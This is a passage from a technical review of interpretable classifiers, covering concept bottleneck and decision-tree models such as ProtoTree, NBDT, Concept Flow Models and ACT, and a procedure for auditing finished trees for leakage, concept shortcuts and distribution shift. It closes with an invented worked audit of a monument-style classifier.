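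Concepts are often correlated in the world, so there is a good case for letting a predictor use those correlations, as people do. A birdwatcher who identifies a species from its head can tell you the colour of its belly without seeing it. A predictor that ignored these correlations would lose useful information, and in the example above it would make twice as many errors in the training region.

The reply is convincing when the correlation has a cause that will persist when people use the model. If every adult of a species has a yellow belly, inferring the belly from the head is about as safe as identifying the species. The link between broken pediments and solomonic columns is weaker, because it comes from a fashion that architects followed only in some places. A link between a bird and the background of its photograph is weaker still, as Koh and colleagues' test with shuffled backgrounds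 showed.

Whether a concept shortcut does harm also depends on how people use the path. It does none if they only want labels for photographs like those in the training set, as the 2025 review acknowledges. But it can mislead someone who uses the path to check the label. If they read "Solomonic column: yes", they will look for a column, even if the score came from the pediment. An interface could mark such answers as inferred, but this requires knowing which parts of the image each score depends on.

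Decisions about unusual cases are the hardest to defend. Suppose that in breast ultrasound, lesions with an irregular shape usually have an irregular margin. A predictor that infers the margin from the shape will be right for most patients but wrong for those whose lesions have an irregular shape and a smooth margin. The tree includes a separate question about the margin to identify those patients.

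## Trees whose concepts are found or named by a machine

Labelling concepts by hand takes a lot of work, because someone has to decide what to look for and then mark it in thousands of photographs. Several designs avoid this work, and they differ mainly in where a node's name comes from. A person may name the finished node after looking at it, a program may infer a name from the classes below the node, or a language model may write one before training. With these designs, nobody has marked whether the named property is present in the training images, so separate evidence is needed that the name fits the node.

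### Nodes that test for an image patch

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2021) describes ProtoTree, a model whose nodes have no names. Each node holds a *prototype*, a list of numbers that represents a small part of an image. An image network turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of cells, each described by a list of the same length, and the node finds the cell closest to its prototype. If the distance between them is $\delta$, the node sends the photograph down its "present" branch with probability $e^{-\delta}$. The probability is 1 for a perfect match and one half at a distance of 0.69. The rest of the model is a soft tree, and the whole model trains on class labels alone.

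After training, Nauta and colleagues replace each prototype with the nearest cell from the training photographs and show the matching patch. This hardly changes the model, because the prototypes for CUB are on average 0.002 away from a real cell. Each node tests whether some part of an input photograph resembles its patch. The viewer has to decide whether the patch stands for a red chest, a smooth texture or something else.

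A tree of depth nine starts with 511 prototypes. Removing the leaves that favour no species cuts this to about 202 without reducing accuracy. Nauta and colleagues then compared three ways of predicting from the pruned tree, averaged over five training runs:

| Prediction from | Accuracy on CUB | Same label as the soft tree |
|---|---|---|
| The average of all leaves | 82.20% | – |
| The most probable leaf | 82.19% | 99.9% |
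| Hard routing | 82.07% | 98.7% |

Converting to a single path therefore loses almost no accuracy here, and the path has 8.3 questions on average. The accuracy is not comparable with that of most other trees on CUB, because the image network had already trained on a large collection of plant and animal photographs.

Some of the patches show background. One tree separates the Gray Catbird from the Black Tern by a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs usually have sky or water around them. The path for a White-breasted Nuthatch includes a patch of sky as well as the white chest. These are shortcuts, but the reader can see them in the patches. If the node that separates the catbird from the tern were labelled "grey wing" instead, the reader could not tell from the path that it responded to leaves.

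Other patches are harder to interpret. Nauta and colleagues found that prototypes near the root were sometimes unclear, probably because one patch has to divide all 200 species into two groups. They also found that the model sometimes scored an image as highly similar to a patch when a person could not see why. In a network this deep, each cell of the grid also depends on a much larger area of the photograph than the displayed patch shows, so even a clear patch may omit part of what the node responds to.

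### Names guessed from the classes below a node

Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2021), in *NBDT*, start from an ordinary image network that is already trained. Its last layer holds one list of weights per class, and a class scores highly when the image's features line up with its weights. The method repeatedly pairs classes, and then groups of classes, whose weights are similar, until they form a tree. Each node gets the average of the weights of all the classes below it. If $n_j$ is that average for child $j$ and $x$ is the list of image features, node $i$ sends the image to child $j$ with probability

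$$p(j\mid i)=\frac{e^{\,n_j\cdot x}}{\sum_{j'}e^{\,n_{j'}\cdot x}}$$

where $j'$ runs over the node's children. The network then trains further, with an added loss on the path probabilities. The prediction is the most probable leaf, and accuracy barely suffers. On ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, the tree reached 76.60 percent against 77.23 percent for the original network.

The node names come afterwards from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. A node above "dog" and "cat" gets the name of their closest shared category, "mammal". But the network groups classes by appearance, and WordNet has no category for many visual similarities. Wan and colleagues give as examples pencils and wires, which are both cylindrical, and fish and boats, which both appear in water. A node that separated things in water from things on land would get a much vaguer name.

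To test the names, Wan and colleagues trained a tree on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten everyday classes, and gave its nodes images of classes it had never seen. A turtle, for instance, should go to the "animal" side of a node named "animal vs. vehicle":

| Node | Unseen classes | Tree | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal vs. vehicle | 71 | 74.79% | 66.08% |
| Placental vs. vertebrate | 36 | 54.89% | 45.50% |
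| Carnivore vs. ungulate | 19 | 67.78% | 51.37% |
| Motor vehicle vs. craft | 9 | 77.78% | 69.33% |

The first row is the fairest comparison, because every CIFAR-10 class is either an animal or a vehicle. In the other rows, the network can be marked wrong for predicting a class that belongs to neither side, while the node always picks one of the two. The results partly support the names, but the node still put a quarter of the unseen animals and vehicles on the wrong side. The node named "placental vs. vertebrate" was only slightly more accurate than random guessing would be on a balanced set.

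Wan and colleagues also ran three surveys. In the first, people picked which of three images the model had misclassified, using either saliency maps with class probabilities or the tree's decisions without the last step. They gave 87 correct answers out of 600 with the saliency maps and 237 with the tree. Guessing would give about 200, so the tree helped only a little and the saliency maps misled people, although the paper describes the tree's result as nearly three times better. The tree helped little partly because about 37 percent of its errors happen at the last step, which the survey hid.

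The second survey used images so blurred that only 27 percent of unaided answers were right. People then saw two competing predictions, one from the original network with a saliency map and one from the tree with its path. Each model was right on 30 percent of the images, and both were wrong on the other 40 percent. People agreed with the tree 52 percent of the time and with the network 28 percent. Wan and colleagues count this as improved trust, but the two models were equally accurate, so the tree's accuracy did not justify the extra agreement.

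In the third survey, both models gave the same label and people chose which explanation they trusted more. Of the 374 who chose one, 65.9 percent preferred the tree. On misclassified images, the share rose to 73.5 percent. A readable path can evidently make a wrong label more convincing. This matters a great deal if the names on the tree's nodes are guesses.

### Concepts written before training

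Wang and Paschke's Concept Flow Models attach the names first. They build on CLIP, a network trained on photographs and captions so that a picture and a phrase that describes it get similar lists of numbers. In the version used for most of their experiments, each list has 512 numbers. The method has five steps:

1. Build the class hierarchy as described earlier, using the average CLIP list of each class's training photographs. Undo the merges between very similar groups, which leaves fewer nodes with more branches each.
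2. Ask a language model to name each node from the list of classes below it.
3. Ask a language model for short visual phrases about each class, showing it sample photographs and the names of neighbouring classes. Discard phrases that contain a class name or nearly repeat another phrase.
4. At each node, pool the phrases for the classes below. Fit a regression that predicts the class from the image–phrase similarities, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and keep the phrases with the largest weights.
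5. Train the tree.

For the main comparison with other models, Wang and Paschke skipped the third step and used phrases a language model had written for LaBo, an earlier system.

The number of concepts a node receives is

$$r_v=\max\big(\alpha\,|\mathrm{Ch}(v)|+(1-\alpha)B,\;r_{\min}\big)$$

where $|\mathrm{Ch}(v)|$ is the number of branches at node $v$, $B$ is the average number of concepts per node, and $\alpha$ balances the two. For CUB, $\alpha$ is 0.8 and $B$ is 100, so a node with two branches gets about 22 concepts and a node with 100 branches gets 100.

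To route a photograph, a node compares it with each of its phrases and takes weighted sums of the similarities:

$$p_{v\to j}(x)=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{\tilde z\,\tilde C_v^{\top}W_v}{T_v}\right)$$

Here $\tilde z$ is the photograph's CLIP list and $\tilde C_v$ has one row for each of the node's phrases. The list and each row are scaled to have length 1 as vectors. $W_v$ holds one weight for each phrase and branch. The *softmax* turns the branches' scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and a lower temperature $T_v$ makes them more extreme. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.25 to "fur texture" and 0.15 to "side doors". If the first phrase has a weight of 10 for "animal", the second has a weight of 10 for "vehicle", and the other two weights are 0, the scores are 2.5 and 1.5. The probability of "animal" is then 0.73 at a temperature of 1 and 0.88 at a temperature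 of 0.5.

A class's score is the product of the probabilities along its path and a trained correction for that class. As printed, the loss has no lower limit, because training could raise every correction forever, so the code presumably rescales the class scores. Larger weights could do everything the temperature does, but removing the temperature lowered accuracy on CUB from 65.8 to 62.6 percent, so it must make training easier.

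Training changes only the weights, temperatures and class corrections. CLIP stays frozen, so the label loss cannot make a concept score drift from the meaning of its name, which is the main danger of joint training. However, no concept loss trains the score to match its name, so the score depends on whatever CLIP associates with the phrase.

Wang and Paschke compare the tree with LaBo, which is a flat bottleneck, and with a *linear probe*, a linear classifier that uses the CLIP lists directly. They use the same number of concepts for both bottlenecks. The number of *effective concepts* is the average number used to predict a class. UCF101 consists of frames from videos of human actions, and TinyImageNet of small photographs of everyday things. The results are averages over three runs, so they differ slightly from the single results given earlier:

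| Dataset | Classes | Linear probe | LaBo | Tree | Effective concepts, LaBo | Effective concepts, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.59% | 90.93% | 91.59% | 58 | 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 77.53% | 70.98% | 72.29% | 184 | 55 |
| UCF101 | 101 | 95.00% | 84.62% | 84.60% | 191 | 46 |
| CUB | 200 | 71.68% | 65.13% | 65.68% | 358 | 109 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 75.25% | 69.86% | 70.79% | 369 | 92 |

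The tree matches the flat bottleneck with far fewer concepts per class. Both lose between 3 and 10 points to the linear probe.

The figure of 7 for CIFAR-10 looks too low. Every node has at least two classes below it, so if the tree used all 60 concepts, each would count for at least two of the ten classes, and the average would be at least 12 concepts per class. The measure must leave out many concepts or count them in some other way.

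### The random-word test

Does the tree need its concepts to mean anything? Wang and Paschke replaced them with phrases of one to five words drawn at random from an English word list, such as "glowing arc monument", and trained the models again:

| Dataset | Tree, real concepts | Tree, random words | Share of accuracy kept | Flat bottleneck, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.59% | 76.46% | 83% | 89.20% |
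| CIFAR-100 | 72.29% | 62.00% | 86% | 68.50% |
| UCF101 | 84.60% | 72.76% | 86% | 79.15% |
| CUB | 65.68% | 47.08% | 72% | 52.23% |
| TinyImageNet | 70.79% | 64.89% | 92% | 68.78% |

Random words work so well because each node takes a weighted sum of the image's similarities to several phrases. That sum equals the image's similarity to a single list of numbers, the weighted sum of the phrases' own lists. With 512 sufficiently different phrases, a node could produce any list and so match any linear classifier on the CLIP features, whatever the phrases meant. With fewer phrases it can produce only some lists, but often one of them is good enough. In a separate test on ImageNet with 1,000 concepts, the flat bottleneck with random words scored 72.82 percent, almost the same as the linear probe's 73.03.

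Wang and Paschke claim that the hierarchy limits leakage, the label information that scores carry beyond the true concepts. They first assume that a linear classifier can separate the classes in CLIP's features. A flat bottleneck can then stay accurate with a number of random phrases proportional to $d$, the length of CLIP's feature list. A tree with $m$ nodes needs a number proportional to $md$, because each node has its own groups to separate and uses its own phrases. In the second part of their argument, they assume that each node has a small set of real concepts that separates its branches. The tree can then be as accurate as the flat model while using only the concepts on one path.

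The second assumption already includes most of the conclusion drawn from it. The experiments support the first part better, although a flat model reached 90 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 64 random phrases, far fewer than 512. When Wang and Paschke spread 60 random phrases over more nodes, accuracy fell from 88 percent with one node to 72 percent with four and 54 percent with nine.

The tree's protection against random phrases comes from giving each node fewer phrases. A tree with 16 random phrases at each of its four nodes scored 76.0 percent, and a flat bottleneck with 16 in total scored 76.9. With 32 phrases instead of 16, the scores were 86.3 and 85.5. A flat bottleneck with a short list could therefore resist random phrases equally well. A better reason to use the tree is that it is more accurate with a short list of real concepts. When a penalty reduced both models to about five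 effective concepts per class on CIFAR-10, the tree scored 90.7 percent and a flat model called PCBM scored 85.9. At three concepts, the scores were 90.6 and 84.4.

The gap between real and random concepts also overstates how much the meaning of the phrases contributes. The real concepts went through the selection in step 4, which keeps the phrases that best predict the labels, while the random phrases appear to have been drawn from a pool without selection. When Wang and Paschke chose real concepts at random in another experiment, the tree's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.3 percent, only about five points higher than with random phrases and about eleven lower than with selected concepts. On CUB, using relevant concepts added about ten points and selecting among them added about eight. The experiments may differ in other ways, so these splits are rough.

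The tree can reach most of its accuracy on TinyImageNet without meaningful concepts, so accuracy there is little evidence of whether a path makes sense. The remaining gap shows that the chosen phrases give the tree useful lists to combine, but not that a phrase's score measures what the phrase describes. For example, "orange streaks" could help identify a bird because CLIP associates the words with that species.

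### Reading the path

That example comes from one of Wang and Paschke's decision paths. The photograph shows a Belted Kingfisher, and the path runs through nodes named "Songbirds & Passerines" and "Colorful & Varied Perching" to the correct species. The activated concepts include "blue-gray head", which fits, and "orange streaks", which the bird in the photograph does not have. Wang and Paschke suggest that CLIP compares the whole picture with the whole phrase, without checking any particular part of the bird. Female Belted Kingfishers have a rust-coloured band across the belly, so the phrase may still fit the species. The first node's name is also wrong, because kingfishers are neither songbirds nor passerines.

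Other paths have similar faults:

- A photograph of weightlifting, whose class is called "clean and jerk", activates "child-sized cleaning tool" at the first node, possibly because of the word "clean".
- A bowling scene activates "colored cue ball markings", which belong to billiards.
- For a Painted Bunting, which has a blue head and a red breast, the last step relies on two phrases about green wing feathers.

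All three labels are correct, and each path has a mass of at least 98.7 percent. The probabilities on a path show how decisively the tree chose its branches, and they can be close to 1 even when the concepts are false. They were lower in the one misclassified example, a parking meter labelled as a reel, whose concepts included "tactical utility belt". The chosen branch at one node had a probability of only 69 percent, which would have been a useful warning, although it came from the split and not from the concepts.

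Even if every concept were right, few people could follow a path that uses 109 of them. The tree for CUB has short paths because it has only four nodes, but those nodes have 203 branches between them and about 100 concepts each. At the last step, the tree may have to choose among dozens of species by a weighted sum of dozens of phrases, which is a flat bottleneck on a smaller scale. Wang and Paschke's diagrams show the top three phrases at each node, but those three may not have decided the branch, because many small weights can outweigh a few large ones. The robot-arm trees of Wen and colleagues, described earlier, needed between three and six single-concept questions per path on average, though for far fewer possible answers.

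As in other soft trees, concepts off the path can also affect which leaf scores highest. This matters little when the path's mass is well above one half, as in the three correct examples, unless the class corrections differ a lot.

The penalty that reduced the CIFAR-10 tree to three concepts per class seems the most promising remedy, and Wang and Paschke recommend it for nodes as large as those for CUB. A CIFAR-10 path with three concepts is easy to read, but shortening a bird tree's paths that much could reduce its accuracy, since telling 200 species apart takes more visual detail than telling a cat from a truck.

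### Machine-made concept labels

A builder could also use a vision-language model instead of a human annotator, then train a concept predictor in the usual way. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, from April 2025, tests this on three datasets with human concept labels. The annotators are CLIP; Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a phrase; and LLaVA, which answers questions about images. All the models have a linear last step instead of a tree, but a tree would receive the same concept labels.

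The quality of the labels varied widely. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces with 39 concepts such as "smiling", LLaVA did best, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67. (*Precision* is the share of "yes" labels that are correct, and *recall* is the share of true cases that the annotator finds.) On computer-generated images of simple shapes, no annotator reached a precision above 0.32, perhaps because such images are rare in the annotators' training data.

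On CUB, Grounding DINO reached 0.97 and 0.90. This is surprisingly good, since even the people who annotated the photographs one by one often disagreed with the same species-level labels. This could happen if the detector were asked only about attributes of the correct species. The models used as annotators are small by current standards. The study left out larger ones because of their cost and notes that they might do better.

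The study's leakage measure is the one described earlier, which adds concepts one at a time, starting with those least correlated with the label. With the first $\ell$ of $k$ concepts, let $g_\ell$ be the $F_1$ score of a linear classifier that uses the predicted values minus that of one that uses the true values. Then

$$\text{LEAK}=\frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(g_\ell,0),\qquad Z=1-\frac1k\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell)$$

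where $F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell)$ is the score with the true values. Suppose there are three concepts, the true ones give scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the predicted ones give 0.8, 0.8 and 0.85. The gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.05, so the sum is 0.5. $Z$ is 1/3, and LEAK is 0.5. It would be 1 if the predicted concepts always gave a perfect score.

The study illustrates leakage with a hypothetical CelebA model that predicts whether a face is male. The picture contains the name of a basketball team, and the model encodes this clue in its score for "young". The score then helps predict the label for a reason unrelated to age.

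The measured results for the trained models are averages over five runs:

| Source of concept labels | CelebA: label | CelebA: concepts | CelebA: LEAK | CUB: label | CUB: concepts | CUB: LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

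The label columns give $F_1$ scores. The study labels its concept scores as area under the ROC curve, but random guessing would score 0.5 on that measure, and a trained model is unlikely to average 0.25. The values look more like area under a precision–recall curve, where random guessing gets a score roughly equal to the concept's frequency. They are still useful for comparing the models.

On CelebA, all three models with machine-labelled concepts predict the final label at least as well as the model with human-labelled concepts, but their concepts are clearly worse. Measuring only final-label accuracy would therefore miss the benefit of human annotation. Even the model with human-labelled concepts leaks, with a score of 0.41.

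On CUB, the CLIP-labelled model has almost the same label score as the human-labelled one, although its concepts are much worse, and its LEAK is only 0.01. As the leakage section explained, a comparison with the true concepts reveals little when those concepts already identify the class, as CUB's species-level attributes do. A low LEAK on CUB is therefore no evidence that the learned concepts are sound.

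### Questions that a language model asks and answers

For text, a language model can both write and answer the question at each node. *ACT* (Agentic Classification Tree; Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) builds such trees for two-class problems, such as deciding from a patient's own description whether the patient has tuberculosis. Each node holds a yes-or-no question in plain language, and the model's answer sends the text down one branch.

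To find a question for a node, the method starts by asking whether the example belongs to the positive class, without saying what that class is. The language model answers this question for every training text at the node. The method then uses the *Gini impurity* to measure how mixed the labels are in each of the two resulting groups. The impurity is $1-\sum_y p_y^2$ for a group in which a share $p_y$ has label $y$. A language model compares the correctly and wrongly sorted texts, describes what distinguishes them, and rewrites the question. These steps repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and the node keeps the question with the lowest average impurity, weighted by group size.

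Suppose half of 100 patients have tuberculosis, which gives an impurity of 0.5. The answer to a question about coughing blood is "yes" for 40 patients, 36 of whom have the disease, and "no" for 60, 14 of whom have it. The impurities of the two groups are 0.18 and 0.36, and their weighted average is 0.29. A rewritten question that also mentioned night sweats would replace this one only if it lowered the average.

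Grari and colleagues report that ACT matches or outperforms other ways of prompting a language model on their text benchmarks. The routing is hard from the start, so each text follows exactly one path and there are no soft scores to leak information. The tree isn't differentiable in the sense used here, because TextGrad, the tool that rewrites its questions, uses written advice as "gradients".

The names are also easier to check than in an image tree, because a person can read the same text and answer the same question. This check is still necessary, because a language model could answer "yes" to a question about a symptom the patient never mentioned if the whole description suggests tuberculosis. The search also favours any question that separates the labels, and it treats "yes" as a prediction of the positive class while it refines the wording. The impurity does not prevent a question from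 becoming "does this patient seem to have tuberculosis?", which would separate the patients well without explaining the prediction.

*Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) describes a related method, D-ID3, that keeps more of the standard tree-fitting algorithm. To split a leaf, D-ID3 gives a language model a sample of the leaf's labeled examples, and the model proposes new features. The algorithm then picks the best split from these features and all those proposed higher up the same branch. For images, D-ID3 gives the model only the class names, not the images themselves, so the model has to propose features from its prior knowledge of the classes.

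## Auditing a finished tree

Before relying on a trained tree's paths, an auditor needs photographs not used in training, each with a true label and a true value for every concept in the tree. Those values have to describe the individual photograph, because with CUB's species-level values, a model that only recognises species would pass most of the checks below. The auditor also must be able to read and overwrite the model's concept scores.

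| Check | What to measure | Bad result | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Path agreement | How often the hard tree gives the same label as the model in use | Labels differ on more than a few photographs | The model's label depends on several leaves or on mixed questions |
| 2. Concept accuracy per node | How often each node answers wrongly, among photographs that reach it | Many errors at a node that many photographs reach | A weak concept predictor, or a concept that photographs often hide |
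| 3. True concepts | Label accuracy after replacing every predicted concept by its true value | Accuracy falls | Leakage or a concept shortcut |
| 4. Broken correlations | Concept accuracy where a concept appears without its usual companions | Accuracy drops sharply | The concept tracks one of its companions |

The order matters because an early failure can make later results hard to interpret. For example, if the displayed path did not produce the label, we learn little about the label from the accuracy of the path's answers.

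### Running the checks

The auditor first converts the tree to hard routing, as described earlier, and counts the labels that change. If the hard tree replaces the soft one, the remaining checks should use the hard tree. The thresholds are also worth reading at this stage, because one far from 0.5 can be a sign of leakage.

For the second check, let $n_i$ be the number of test photographs that reach node $i$, and $e_i$ the share of them that it answers wrongly. The share of wrong answers among all the answers on the paths is

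$$\bar e=\frac{\sum_i n_i e_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

A root with a 2 percent error rate gives 20 wrong answers on 1,000 photographs, while a deep node with a 10 percent error rate gives only five on its 50 photographs. The average can hide a bad node, so the auditor should also check each node separately, with separate error rates for "yes" and "no". Checking deep nodes requires a large test set. A tree of depth eight has up to 128 nodes on its lowest level, so 6,000 photographs leave an average of 47 for each. If a node's true error rate is 5 percent, an estimate from 47 photographs is typically off by about three percentage points.

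The third check replaces predicted concepts with true ones to separate errors in the concepts from errors in the tree. Accuracy normally rises, and the size of the rise shows how much the predictor's mistakes reduced it. If accuracy is low even with true concepts, the tree's questions or leaf labels are inadequate. If accuracy falls after the replacement, the model was getting useful information from concept scores that did not match their names.

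Yin (2026), in *Concept bottleneck models for interpretable variable star classification with Gaia DR3*, reports such a fall. The task is to sort stars of changing brightness into six classes, using twelve concepts such as the period and amplitude of the change. A small neural network predicts the class from the concepts. In one version, another network learns the concepts from the brightness measurements of 2,500 stars. This model was 92.9 percent accurate with its own concept scores. Yin then added noise to all the scores, which lowered accuracy to 52.7 percent. Replacing the noisy scores with the true values raised it only to 68.5 percent, 24 points below the original accuracy.

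(Yin describes this as recovering 73.7 percent of the lost accuracy, but that figure is 68.5 divided by 92.9. The true values restored 15.8 of the 40.2 lost points, or 39 percent.)

For the fourth check, the auditor has to guess what a concept predictor might be using instead of the concept. The training annotations can help because they show which concepts tend to occur together, and the auditor can also consider backgrounds and other features that nobody annotated. Koh and colleagues suggest that their bottleneck models coped better than an ordinary network when bird backgrounds changed because each concept appears in several species, so the predictor sees it against several backgrounds. A concept found in only one class lacks this protection. All three questions in the monument tree test for an element typical of a single style, so the predictor could be detecting anything else typical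 of that style instead.

### Correcting an answer

An intervention replaces a predicted concept with a corrected value and recomputes the label. In a tree, this can send the input down another branch, so questions that previously had no effect now matter. Take a Baroque facade with a solomonic column and no horseshoe or pointed arch. The predictor gives it scores of 0.6 for a horseshoe arch, 0.7 for a pointed arch and 0.9 for a solomonic column:

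| Corrections so far | Path | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | Horseshoe arch: yes | Hispanic-Muslim |
| No horseshoe arch | Horseshoe arch: no; pointed arch: yes | Gothic |
| No horseshoe arch, no pointed arch | Horseshoe arch: no; pointed arch: no; solomonic column: yes | Baroque |

The first correction only replaces one wrong label with another. If the user had corrected the pointed arch first, the label would not have changed, because the path did not include the question about it. In a tree, unlike in a linear layer, the effect of a correction depends on the other answers. Users should therefore start at the root and read the new path after each correction.

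The second check may not cover the questions that a photograph reaches after a correction. It measures each node on the photographs that the model's own answers send there, but a correction sends the node photographs that had gone elsewhere. The auditor should therefore repeat the check with each photograph routed by its true concepts.

A tree makes it easier to choose which answers to correct, because a user who works down from the root needs to check at most one per level.

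In 2020, Koh and colleagues introduced interventions on bottleneck models, replacing predicted concept values with true ones to simulate an expert's corrections. Their knee model used ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. Correcting just two concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained version was slightly worse than the others when no concepts were corrected but the best when all ten were, as expected, since its label part had learned from true values. Giving the true concepts to a joint model with $\lambda=0.01$ slightly increased its error, so that model would have failed the third check.

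For the birds, Koh and colleagues corrected groups of related concepts, such as all the wing colours, in random order. They corrected only concepts about parts of the bird that were visible in the photograph. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups, and they suggest that many of the corrections were irrelevant to the bird. They consider the results optimistic because the simulated experts never made mistakes and every bird of a species had the same concept values.

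Neither experiment used a tree, and the form of the label part evidently affects how much corrections help. When Koh and colleagues replaced the knee model's small neural network with a linear layer, accuracy before correction was similar but corrections helped less, and the researchers could not explain why.

Correcting a concept helps only if the tree uses it as its name suggests. In the earlier example of leakage, correcting the pointed-arch scores would cut the number of correctly labelled Baroque and Renaissance facades from 40 to 25. Similarly, when the tree relies on a concept shortcut, correcting a false "solomonic column: yes" can turn a right label into a wrong one.

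### Correction when the photographs change

Corrections would be most valuable on unusual inputs, such as a noisy X-ray that a doctor can still read. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested corrections on such inputs by adding specks of noise to test photographs and then correcting the concepts. They compared plain bottleneck models with models that let extra information bypass the named concepts. One of the bypass models, CEM, represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. A correction selects the concept's "yes" list or its "no" list, but both depend on the photograph.

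The bypass greatly improves accuracy on clean photographs when concepts are missing. These are the results without corrections, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Birds, 25% of the concepts | Animals, 10% of the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 56.5% | 76.3% |
| CEM | 74.4% | 90.1% |
| MixCEM | 74.5% | 88.7% |

However, CEM remained much less accurate on noisy photographs than on clean ones, even after the researchers had corrected every concept. They call this *leakage poisoning*, because the noise still reaches the label through the lists. With every concept corrected, the plain bottleneck had the same accuracy on clean and noisy photographs, because a correction there writes the same fixed value for every photograph.

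MixCEM, the model that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose, gives each concept a fixed list plus a part that depends on the photograph:

$$c_i^{\pm}=\bar c_i^{\pm}+\big(1-H(\hat p_i)\big)\,r_i^{\pm}(x)$$

Here $\bar c_i^{\pm}$ is the fixed "yes" or "no" list for concept $i$, $r_i^{\pm}(x)$ is the part that depends on photograph $x$, and $H(\hat p_i)$ is the entropy in bits of the predicted probability $\hat p_i$. The part that depends on the photograph keeps 53 percent of its strength at a probability of 0.9 and disappears at 0.5. The design relies on the observation that concept predictions were much less certain on noisy photographs. With a tenth of the concepts, corrected MixCEM models improved on CEM by up to about 48 percent on noisy photographs of animals, but they did not always regain the accuracy they had on clean photographs.

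A hard tree that tests only named concepts behaves like the plain bottleneck. Once someone has corrected every answer on the path, the rest of the photograph cannot affect the label. The concepts and the tree's layout then limit accuracy, as they do on clean photographs. A residual channel would raise that limit but could bring back leakage poisoning.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also propose a minimum standard for corrections: a corrected model should be at least as accurate as the best possible guess from the corrected concepts alone. A tree can fail this standard if the user stops correcting too early. In the imaginary collection of 100 facades, someone who knows only which facades have a horseshoe arch can label 50 correctly by guessing a single style for the other 75. If the user corrects only the horseshoe arch and the tree always gets the pointed arch wrong, the tree labels just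 the 25 Hispanic-Muslim facades correctly.

Without corrections, a bottleneck does not guarantee that accuracy will hold when the inputs change. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models* (2024) reports large drops in accuracy both when noise altered the images and when some of their high-level content changed.

### Finding the concept that has shifted

When a model performs worse on photographs from a new source, the concept scores can show where to look. The auditor compares each concept's scores on the old and new photographs, which requires no new labels. A common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

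$$D=\max_t\,\big|F_{\text{old}}(t)-F_{\text{new}}(t)\big|$$

where $F(t)$ is the share of scores at or below $t$. It is 0 when the two sets of scores have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap at all. For a hard concept, it is simply the difference between the two shares of "yes" answers.

Yin used this measure on a model that takes its twelve concepts directly from the catalogue of the Gaia space telescope. The model was 94.4 percent accurate on Gaia data. On 240 stars from OGLE, a survey from the ground, it was 17.5 percent accurate, barely better than the 16.7 percent expected from guessing, and it put every star in the same class. The shifts included:

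| Concept | $D$ |
|---|---|
| Period | 0.07 |
| Skewness of the brightness values | 0.10 |
| Amplitude | 0.33 |
| $R_{31}$, a ratio that describes the shape of the brightness curve | 0.75 |
| Stetson K, an index of variability | 0.89 |
| Significance of the period | 0.99 |

The largest shift occurs because the two datasets calculate the significance of the period with different formulas, so the concept has the same name in both but measures different things. A tree with a threshold on that concept might send nearly every OGLE star down the same branch.

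Identifying the shifted concepts did not repair the model. Replacing the three worst with values derived from OGLE left accuracy at about 17 percent. Yin then set every concept for each star to the typical OGLE value for the star's true class, and accuracy still did not recover. Those values should have made the classes easy to tell apart, so the label part must have depended on how the concepts looked in Gaia. Training further on 60 percent of the OGLE data raised accuracy to 53.3 percent. With the same concepts and extra data, a random forest, which combines many trees, reached 96.3 percent.

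A large $D$ can occur even when a concept predictor works correctly. If the new photographs contain more Gothic buildings, the pointed-arch scores should rise. Yin's samples had equal numbers of each class, so this can't explain a large $D$ there. A small $D$ can also be misleading. If broken pediments are equally common in a new region but no longer occur with solomonic columns, a column predictor that detects pediments gives the same share of "yes" answers as before. The auditor therefore still has to annotate some of the new photographs and repeat the second check.

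### A worked audit

The figures in this example are invented. A heritage office receives a monument tree with the three questions from the first section and tests it on 400 facades, 100 in each style. Eighty of the Baroque facades have a solomonic column. The tree labels 384 facades correctly, an accuracy of 96 percent.

Converting the model from soft to hard routing changes the label on 3 of the 400 facades, so the two versions agree on 99.25 percent of them. The office accepts this difference and uses the hard tree, which is the version with the 96 percent accuracy.

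For the second check, the office will accept an error rate of up to 10 percent for either answer at any node:

| Question | Facades that reach it | Correct when the element is present | Correct when it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe arch? | 400 | 99 of 100 | 299 of 300 |
| Pointed arch? | 300 | 98 of 99 | 200 of 201 |
| Solomonic column? | 201 | 78 of 80 | 110 of 121 |

Of the 901 answers, 17 are wrong, or 1.9 percent. The highest error rate is 9.1 percent, on facades without a column, so the tree passes.

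In the third check, true concepts lower the accuracy from 96 to 95 percent. A one-point fall would be easy to ignore, but the results for each style show where it comes from:

| Style | Correct with predicted concepts | Correct with true concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic-Muslim | 99 | 100 |
| Gothic | 98 | 100 |
| Baroque | 88 | 80 |
| Renaissance | 99 | 100 |

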